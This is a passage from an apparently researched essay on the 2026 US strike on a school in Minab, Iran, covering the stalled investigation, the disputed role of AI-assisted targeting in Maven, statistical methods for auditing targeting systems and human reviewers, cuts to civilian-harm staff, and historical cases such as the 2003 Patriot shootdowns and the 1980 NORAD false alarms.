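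The third stage of the damage assessment had still not begun in early July. In this stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's three sources said commanders almost always order this review soon after a noteworthy strike, and that its absence in such a case was unprecedented. One acknowledged that it would not have settled who was at fault, but said investigators could have used it as evidence.

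A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time because the investigation had to be separate from Central Command and any agency involved in the strike. The delay after April came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

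This argument has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing the consequences of its own work. But it also applies to Central Command, which used the data, and the Pentagon let Central Command hold the finished report. One of Cohen's sources also insisted that both reviews could have gone ahead together. The military could have dealt with the conflict of interest by keeping the DIA's analysis separate from the question of blame.

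The sources suspected a political motive. In 2025 the DIA began a third-stage assessment without an explicit request, and it contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment leaked, infuriating the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. DIA analysts may have been less willing to start a review unprompted in 2026, although no document has confirmed that this is why the Minab review did not happen.

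The secrecy also had a practical drawback. Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what service members involved in the strike had told investigators. Other officers were still planning strikes on Iran from the same databases. A warning that certain kinds of entry were unreliable could have helped them immediately, even if it took another year to decide who was to blame.

Pressure from Congress grew over the summer. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported on 13 July that some two dozen Democratic senators had written to Hegseth and Cooper asking for an unclassified account of what had gone wrong and what the department was doing to prevent a recurrence. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information.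 Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, 271 days after the strike and about seven months after the general submitted the first version of the report. The analysts' early work took a week, and the first investigation took no more than two months. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the command that carried out the strike had the report.

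### The dispute over AI's part

Many people suspected from the first days that AI was involved. Klare notes that senior US officials said openly that the campaign relied on Maven. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". None of this establishes that any model picked the school. GZERO Media observes that people tend to blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

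Even Claude's general role is uncertain. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two descriptions may refer to the same process, since an officer could turn a point of interest into a target, but they give very different impressions of how much the software decided. When reporters asked whether AI had played a part in the school strike, Hegseth's office sent them to Central Command, which declined to comment.

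The first detailed accounts attributed the strike to human error. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake, but officials thought this was unlikely and considered it a common kind of human mistake. The newspaper compared it with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when US forces relying on outdated maps hit the wrong building, long before systems like Maven existed.

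A week later Albergotti went further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare many more images than people can, and even a simple internet search would have turned up the school. He also pointed out that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed target the military had known about for years.

The second point is stronger than the first. An old, fixed target would already have been in the database, and planners did not need a model to find it. But nobody has tested whether the software available in February would have recognised the building as a school, and it could have helped only if someone had used it to check. Both March accounts also appeared before the general submitted a report.

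Bloomberg's September report on the unreleased findings gave AI a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators concluded that outdated intelligence, old satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed to the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also mentions cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its headline overstates the finding, in which reliance on Palantir's system was one of several contributing causes. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

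The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because "over-reliance on AI" describes how people used the software. If Maven displayed the database entry unchanged, with the school listed as part of a naval base, the software would have worked as designed, as Palantir's statement implies, and the cause would still be an outdated record, as officials said in March. Staff could still have relied too much on Maven if they assumed that anything on its screen had already been checked. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, similarly argues that the site changed, the intelligence record did not, and the mistake then passed through the targeting process.

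The software could also have contributed by speeding up planning, even if it made no error. Maven lets staff prepare a strike in minutes, which once took hours or days. If planning gets faster but staff check old records no faster, a larger share of targets will reach a commander unchecked unless someone slows the process down. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is plausible for Minab, but the officials were talking about the war as a whole, and bad records have also led to strikes on the wrong building when planning was much slower.

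### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

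These changes fit the known causes well. An automatic comparison with public maps or websites might have flagged the Minab school, and some targeting experts had suggested such a check to the Los Angeles Times. The check would not need to be very precise. Suppose that 20 of 13,000 planned targets are civilian buildings, and that the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Staff would receive 18 correct flags and 649 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be right. But if each review took an hour, staff could review every flag in 667 hours, compared with 13,000 hours to recheck every target. They would still miss two of the civilian buildings. These figures are illustrative, since officials do not appear to have published any results for the new checks.

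A flag is also useful only if someone acts on it. Commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings, and it is unclear whether they can bypass the new ones too. Staff may also treat a target without a flag as safe to strike. If a model runs the check, analysts may be unable to tell whether it found evidence that a building was military or had no recent data about it.

Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the authoritative databases on its own. If it flags a building as a probable school, a person has to get the official entry changed, which is the step that failed after 2019. The flag appears in the program that staff use to plan strikes, whereas the analyst's note sat in a separate tool. But a planner using another program connected to the same database may still see the building listed as a naval base.

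This restriction makes sense because software that could rewrite the official record could also mislabel a real school as a missile store across every connected system. It would be safer for Maven to send a proposed correction to the organisation responsible for the entry and block strikes on the building until that organisation replied. Officials have not said whether the new version does this.

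Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they do not get them. The developers made dozens of changes within about seven months, which suggests that at least some of the work could have been done before the war. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to another strike like the one in Minab.

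### Evidence that would show a model's fault

People could understand the known errors in the Minab case once they looked. Analysts could compare a database entry with a satellite picture and see that the building had changed. Investigators could ask who had received a warning and what they did with it. Model opacity did not make the cause hard to find, nor does it explain why the findings were still unpublished in late November.

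To show that a model had also failed, investigators would need records of what the software did with this building. The software would be partly at fault if a model gave the site a high priority because of evidence unrelated to the old entry, or if a language model's summary left out the warning about the entry's age, but not if Maven only displayed the entry and the warning. The public does not have those records, and "reliance on AI" could describe either case.

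## Noticing that the system is making errors

Reporters found public evidence of the Minab school within days of the strike. Most wrong outputs don't attract that kind of attention. If a model labels an empty warehouse as a missile store and a strike destroys it, the label may stay in the database permanently, because the people who know it was empty have no way to correct the record.

### Why errors stay hidden

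Staff can count an error only if they learn the truth about the target, which they often don't. A strike destroys much of the evidence, and the analysts who assess the damage do not normally check whether the target folder was correct. The people who know what a building contained are usually on the enemy's side, and enemy forces hide launchers, set out decoys and make claims about civilian deaths that US officers have reason to doubt.

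In May 2026 the top US commander in the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). Journalists had corroborated the Minab strike from satellite images and video, so the means existed in at least one case, but the military has to assign someone to use them.

A system can also get worse without any visible sign through drift, a change in conditions that makes its inputs differ from its training data or original tests. Suppose a recognition model mislabels 2% of objects in the desert and 17% of objects in towns. If 80% of the objects are in the desert and the rest are in towns, its overall error rate is 5%. If the fighting moves so that half the objects are in towns, the rate rises to 9.5%, although nobody has changed the model. Snow, new camouflage or a different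 sensor can also raise the rate.

Errors are also hard to see in a language model's output because a false summary reads as smoothly as a true one. Maven's first users, by contrast, could tell that something was wrong when boxes flickered on and off. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures. Defense One cites research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on answers even when they knew them to be wrong. That research was not about targeting, but a former senior military official who had worked on combat AI told the magazine that the Pentagon, in its hurry, may not have set up any monitoring of such effects.

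The developers may not notice errors either. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

### Confidence scores and the 2021 Air Force trial

Users could treat a recognition model's low confidence score as a warning. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are correct.

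In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a trial in which an experimental target recogniser's confidence scores were far too high. The recogniser had performed well when its sensor searched for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it was right only about 25% of the time on this data, while its stated confidence was 90%. Air Force Times gives the same figures but describes the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", whereas the earlier account describes a test with a changed sensor and viewing angle, not a combat mission.

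Simpson blamed the training data. Developers can usually fix such a fault by adding more varied images, but images of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than images of pedestrians, so developers often generate artificial ones. The model's opacity would have hidden the fault from a user, who would have seen a score of 90% and no sign that the viewing angle was new to the model.

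Checking ten random outputs would have been enough to expose the problem. If a recogniser's outputs with 90% scores are right 90% of the time, the chance that five or fewer of the ten are right is about 0.2%. If they are right only 25% of the time, that chance is 98%. A small gap between score and accuracy would take more checks to detect.

The trial also reveals a weakness in the common proposal to let confidence scores determine how forces respond to an identification. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) suggests that forces could act immediately on high-confidence identifications, send medium ones to a person and collect more information on low ones. Shared rules would help, since NATO members apply different confidence thresholds. But if forces had used the Air Force recogniser this way, they might have acted immediately on outputs that were wrong three times out of four. A command should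 use such a scheme only after checking the scores against results in the conditions where it is fighting.

### How to audit a system in use

A command first has to decide what counts as an error, which could be a wrong label from a recognition model, or a false statement or missing warning from a language model. Officers also need to agree on how certain an identification must be. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the level of confidence officers need before they treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan under review had asked only for common terminology. Without a common standard, one command may record an identification as an error when another would consider it a reasonable guess.

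Staff then draw a random sample of outputs and check whether each one is correct. If they check only the easiest cases, they may get a misleading result. In the example of the desert and the towns, staff whose drones could watch only the desert would measure an error rate of 2%, however high the error rate was in the towns. Staff also need to check the outputs against evidence that the system did not use. An auditor who compared the Minab target with the authoritative database would have marked it correct, because the mistake was in the database.

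Checking a sample of alerts does not reveal missed targets. The launcher-detection system in the earlier example scanned 10,000 objects, issued 288 alerts and missed 10 launchers. Those 10 are among the 9,712 objects it did not flag, so staff would have to check about 970 of them, on average, to find one missed launcher.

Once they have verified the sample, auditors can group the outputs by confidence score and compare each group's score with how often its outputs were correct. They should also record how often users override the system. A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that users have stopped checking. Trainers can distinguish the two by adding known errors to an exercise and counting how many users catch. Kreps suggests a related exercise in which several units receive identical inputs and commanders compare their responses. This would reveal inconsistent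 practice, but not an error that every unit accepts.

Kreps also recommends attaching the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation. The version matters because a model may change during an audit. In Ukraine, developers have delivered updates within days to Delta, a system that combines battlefield data. If auditors pool results from several versions, an older version's good record can hide a fault in a newer one.

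### How many outputs to verify

The last step is to set an alarm level, the number of errors at which someone with authority has to act. Suppose a command expects 5% of outputs to be wrong and wants to know if the rate has doubled to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 5% (a one-sided 5% test), and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate is really 10% (80% power). If *p*₀ is the expected rate and *p*₁ the higher one, the number of verified outcomes it needs is approximately

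*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² = (0.359 + 0.253)² / 0.05² ≈ 150.

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

On average, 150 outcomes include 7.5 errors at the expected rate and 15 at the doubled rate. Because errors are counted in whole numbers, the command cannot get exactly the chances it wanted. If it sets the alarm at 13 errors, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the doubled rate. At 12 errors, those chances are 7% and 83%.

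If staff can verify only one output in 20, about 3,000 outputs pass before they have verified 150. At a 10% error rate, 300 of those 3,000 are wrong, which is 150 more than expected. Maven helped US forces strike about 340 targets a day early in the Iran war. At that rate, if each target counted as one output, 3,000 outputs would take about nine days, plus the time needed to verify the last few.

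Smaller increases in the error rate take longer to detect, and more extra errors get through in the meantime. The table assumes an expected error rate of 5% and the same test.

| New error rate | Verified outcomes needed | Outputs that pass if staff verify 1 in 20 | Errors beyond the expected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 7.5% | 540 | 10,800 | 270 |
| 6% | 3,120 | 62,400 | 620 |

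These figures are for one overall error rate. A command that wanted separate rates for five kinds of terrain would need 150 outcomes from each.

Verifying one output in five instead of one in 20 would cut the 3,000 outputs to 750. Staff would still do 150 checks, but they would have to do them four times as fast. At two drone-hours each, the checks take 300 drone-hours, which a commander in the middle of a campaign may prefer to use for finding new targets. That is a poor choice if the system's error rate has doubled, but the commander cannot know whether it has without the checks.

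Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch every real error but also reject 5% of the correct outputs, a system that is wrong 5% of the time will appear to be wrong almost 10% of the time, and the auditors will raise an alarm about a model that has not changed.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the model's errors

An audit might seem unnecessary if a person reviews every output. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general in charge of battle-network programs, made a limited version of this argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He said that in narrow uses, operators have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work.

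The main threat to this safety net is automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

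Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so the higher rate in the middle group shows more reliance on AI but not necessarily more mistakes. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, so warning people about poor test results might have little effect on how they use a system.

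Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

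This is encouraging, and it fits Cropsey's argument about narrow tasks. Military education may have helped, but the experiment does not establish that. The cadets were volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did. They also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, although adjusting for this difference in skill did not remove the gap.

The cadets caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because they also made mistakes of their own. If they were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, then before seeing the AI's advice they would have misidentified 23 of every 100 aircraft that it got wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the AI would have agreed with them on those 23. They would have switched from right to wrong on about eight more, leaving 31 of the 100 errors uncorrected. The same rough calculation for the public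 gives 66 uncorrected errors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant changed an answer, so the 45% seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change. The total of 516 rounds for the cadets supports this reading, because it is close to the 524 expected if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice.

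Targeting staff usually have more than ten seconds and can consult colleagues, but they may lack anything like the guide to wings and tails that the participants used to check the advice. The reviewers at Minab had only the old entry. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues that a decision by a person who depends on an opaque or poorly validated system does not by itself meet commanders' legal duty to verify targets, and that commanders must also assess the system's reliability.

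Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 3% of all outputs are errors that get through. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of its errors, 3% still get through. A command should therefore measure the person and the model together, because a more accurate model may not reduce the errors that get past review.

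The experiments did not test missed targets either, since participants always had an aircraft in front of them.

Time also limits how well people can check for errors. In an Air Force planning exercise called DASH-2, staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. According to ThreatBeat, some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If a person needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. The tools could still be useful if they produced better options, or if staff checked only the best few.

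### The cuts to civilian-harm assessment

Civilian-harm assessors investigate whether a strike harmed civilians and why. They provide some of the verified outcomes that an audit needs, and they can use information from outside the targeting system, such as reports from local people. In 2022, the Pentagon set out a plan for a permanent program for these assessments, after a 2021 missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives.

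The Pentagon's civilian-protection program shrank from just under 200 people before the cuts to about two dozen when the Iran war began, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command's staff for this work fell from 16 to one, although it had said it needed at least nine. If each case took one assessor a week, 16 assessors could complete 150 cases in a little over nine weeks, but one would need almost three years.

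The central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The military had also not begun the third stage of its damage assessment at Minab by early July, so two possible sources of feedback were missing.

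The Army also stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm records, which was still in development and due in October 2025. The inspector general noted that users who tested it had found it unusable. Funding also ended for instructors who trained "red teams", independent groups that challenge a planned strike and look for mistaken identifications. The Joint Staff said it was exploring replacement training with a university.

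Feedback was already weak before the cuts. The department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives, and only a few commands had practised using their assessment teams. Assessors also tend to learn of strikes only when someone reports them, so their cases are not a random sample, and they would probably never hear about a mistaken strike on an empty building.

Pentagon officials have given several reasons for the cuts to the civilian harm reduction program. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake* (Finkelstein, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an 8% reduction in spending outside 17 priorities, aimed particularly at "non-lethal programs". Current and former officials said that Hegseth considered the program "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. The Pentagon's policy chief,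 Elbridge Colby, told the inspector general that the center still had full-time staff, as the law requires, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. At a hearing covered in *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Army Times, 2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to restructuring. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed, saying the program seemed to be "gutted".

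The Joint Staff disagreed with the Army's view that the program was redundant, and none of the commanders whom Hegseth consulted supported abolishing it. Central Command argued that the program made strikes more accurate and warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The inspector general concluded that the department might no longer be able to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

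Sources told CNN that short-staffed teams had probably contributed to the Minab strike, but current and former members of the program told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a full team would have prevented the strike. They were more confident that a full team could have begun inquiries into the deaths immediately.

The effect on learning after a strike is clearer. The Pentagon's annual report confirmed that the 2025 US air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians. But *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that more than a year after a strike on a migrant detention center there, the military had not released the assessments it had promised. Other targeting staff cannot learn from a death toll alone which record or assumption was wrong.

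In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff and putting assessors back in every regional command. In August this was still a proposal. The center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. This could help nine people assess more cases, but if the assistant uses the same databases as the targeting staff, it may repeat the errors the assessors are supposed to find.

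## Finding the cause of an error

Once staff notice an error, someone has to find its cause, because each cause needs a different repair. If a recognition model labels a lorry as a missile launcher, its developers can retrain it on more pictures of lorries. Retraining won't help if the picture was five years old and a launcher was there at the time, or if the model correctly identified a launcher but the map showed it in the wrong yard. These errors can all look the same on the screen of an opaque system.

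Investigators can tell the possible causes of an error apart by experiment. They save the evidence, run the same version of the model on the same inputs, and then change one thing at a time until the wrong output disappears. This requires good records, but not an understanding of how the model works.

### Replaying the output

Evidence of a software error can disappear within hours. New entries overwrite old ones, developers install updates, and an analyst who spots a launcher entered by mistake may delete it, along with the only record of how it got there. Investigators therefore need to copy everything before anyone starts repairs.

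For the lorry, investigators need the exact image the model received, because software often shrinks or sharpens images first. They also need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the surrounding code, and the alert threshold. For a language model, they need the user's question, any hidden instructions from the developer, and every document the software retrieved, as it stood then. In both cases, they need a record of what appeared on the user's screen and what the user did next. The details that Kreps wants attached to every recommendation would cover part of this list, but not what appeared on the screen.

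Keeping pictures of flagged objects is practical. At one megabyte each, a million detections a day would fill one terabyte, about as much as a laptop can hold. Missed launchers are harder to investigate, because nobody knows in advance which unflagged pictures will matter, so the system would have to keep them all.

If the replay gives the same wrong label, the cause lies in the inputs, the model or its settings, and investigators can test each of these. If the output in the log was correct, the fault came later, in the display or in how someone used the output. If the replay gives a different label from the one in the log, investigators may have the wrong version of the model or lack one of its inputs, or the output may vary at random.

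Language models' answers normally vary, because the models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones, favoring the likeliest. Developers can turn this randomness off, but the answers may still vary. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which affects rounding. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After he rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

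When exact replay is impossible, investigators can measure how often a fault occurs. Suppose a language model omits the warning about a record's age from 10% of its summaries. A single replay would probably miss the omission, but 29 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model omits the warning only 1% of the time, investigators need 299 replays for the same chance.

Updates can make a replay impossible. A vendor may retire a model from its servers, and a customer without a copy of the weights cannot run it again. Wood and Rebera also point out that some systems can rewrite their own programs while running, in which case nobody can be certain afterwards which code was in use. A contract requiring the vendor to keep every version it has supplied would solve the first problem, but the second requires the system to save a copy of itself before each change.

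Vendor secrecy leaves a military unit with only part of the record. The unit can save its own questions and the answers it received, while the vendor keeps the hidden instructions, filters and server logs. The vendor could replay the exchange itself, but it would then be investigating its own product, and its staff would need clearance to see the inputs.

Classification can delay an inquiry, even between close allies. On 28 March 2003 a US A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly fired on a British combat vehicle in Iraq, killing one soldier and wounding four. The British board of inquiry waited for the US report, which became available that December. British officials then had to persuade the United States to declassify it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* dates the release of a heavily redacted version to September 2005, two and a half years after the soldier's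 death. A similar delay could occur within one country if the picture, the model and the target folder are on networks that require different clearances.

### Testing one cause at a time

With a working replay, investigators can test the rival causes of the false launcher.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Replace the old picture or record with a current one | The error disappears |
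| Sensor fault | Compare pictures of the same place and time from another sensor | The second sensor shows an ordinary lorry, and the model labels it correctly |
| Model fault | Confirm that the picture is clear and current, then run the model on it | The model still reports a launcher |
| Deception or tampering | Examine the site with a different kind of sensor, and compare the system's files with protected copies | The object is a decoy, or a file has changed and nobody recorded why |
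| Interface | Compare the saved output with what the screen displayed | The output was right, but the screen altered it or left something out |
| Operator | Give the same screen and time limit to other trained staff | Most of them decide differently |

Checking the interface first makes sense because comparing a log with a screenshot takes minutes, while getting a new satellite picture may take days. The operator test also protects people from unfair blame. If nine of ten trained officers make the same mistake with the same screen, disciplining the officer who made it in the field will not prevent others from repeating it.

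Enemy action is the hardest cause to rule out. A working sensor accurately records a good decoy, so every component can pass its test even when the enemy caused the error. Comparing files with a protected copy reveals tampering only if someone made the copy beforehand, and it misses any tampering that took place before the model was approved.

Changing one thing at a time can mislead investigators when there are two faults. Suppose the picture is old and the model also mistakes this type of lorry for a launcher. Replacing the picture does not remove the error, so investigators may wrongly conclude that the picture's age was harmless. They can avoid this by changing two things together, but six possible causes make 15 pairs, and each pair needs its own replay.

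### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system used human-written rules, yet investigators still had trouble establishing why it led crews to fire on allied aircraft. The British Tornado mentioned earlier was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in the time used by the official reports). The battery's radar screen had shown a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

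The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the British board of inquiry investigated why the aircraft had not answered the battery's coded "friend or foe" signal. The board had the wreckage, the flight recorder, witnesses from both countries and close cooperation from the US Army. The aircraft's transponder had worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started. The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off. That left an internal fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The board recommended more research into how the equipment could fail.

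A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but other changes might have prevented it too. The Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board listed eight contributory factors in all, including the crews' training to react quickly and trust the system.

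According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found that the crew had followed the rules. Both accounts can be true, but a force that repaired only its transponders would have left the broad recognition rules in place. Investigators therefore have good reason to list every condition that contributed to an error instead of stopping at the first broken part. In an MIT thesis, McCarthy analysed the Tornado case with a method designed for this purpose, which treats an accident as a failure of the whole system that was supposed to control the risk.

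On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18C over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and their command centre ordered a launch. It is unclear how far the two shootdowns had the same cause. The system reported the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and White's jet as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the published summary of the investigation gave no reason for the batteries' mistake.

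That summary came out more than 20 months after White's death. A Central Command spokeswoman said the head of the command had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know its outcome (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The Minab report also spent months under review at Central Command.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the F-16's pilot fired after the battery had targeted the aircraft. The board concluded that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes, but it found weaknesses that affected the whole force, above all in the coded identification system, which had performed badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the support to fix it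 properly. The board's full report is classified.

The fault was also hard to reproduce because it was rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,500 missions. If every mission had carried the same risk, investigators would have needed about 61,000 more for a 95% chance of seeing another shootdown. Recreating the conditions of the two shootdowns could have greatly reduced that number, but only if investigators knew which conditions mattered.

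Raytheon, the manufacturer, may have had some of the relevant knowledge. The Register (2004) published a reporter's account of a Raytheon technician who burst in on a Patriot crew and shouted "Don't shoot!" If the account is accurate, the company's staff could sometimes recognise a false target that a crew could not, and crews without a technician nearby lacked that help.

### The missile-warning false alarms of 1980

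In 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars and passed warnings of missile attack to other command posts. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. The number soon jumped, and bomber crews started their engines. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how staff realised within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing and the command posts' displays did not match.

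The sensors were working, and NORAD's own display, which received its data by another route, never showed the false missiles. The error must therefore have arisen after NORAD had processed the data, on the way to the other command posts. Even so, on 5 June President Carter's national security adviser circulated a fact sheet that described the cause as undetermined (Brzezinski, 1980).

Engineers then tried to reproduce the error by running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, about 85 hours after the first false alarm. False missiles appeared at Strategic Air Command, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a software change after the first alarm to recognise a repeat, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that it did not catch this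 one immediately. NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

The second alarm helped the investigation, but running the replay on the live warning system was dangerous. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A false alarm in November 1979, when simulated attack data got into the live system, had already shown the need for one. A separate test centre began operating in September 1980. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, put its cost at $16 million. An armed force that wants to replay errors in a targeting system also needs a separate test system, so that a false launcher from a test cannot end up in a real target folder.

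Investigators traced the 1980 alarms to a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Technicians checked more than 3,000 wires, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. This seems to conflict with the successful replay on 6 June, but the archive suggests that later attempts may have failed.

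By August investigators were almost certain which chip had failed but still did not know why, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980). Brown also blamed the software's weak error checks and the NORAD staff's inability to see what they were sending. He thought correcting any one of these three faults beforehand would have prevented the false alarms or ended them sooner. Replacing the chip would have left 552 similar circuit boards in the system, so engineers added stronger error checks and a display of outgoing messages. The main computer was to stay out of use for about another three months while they installed the checks.

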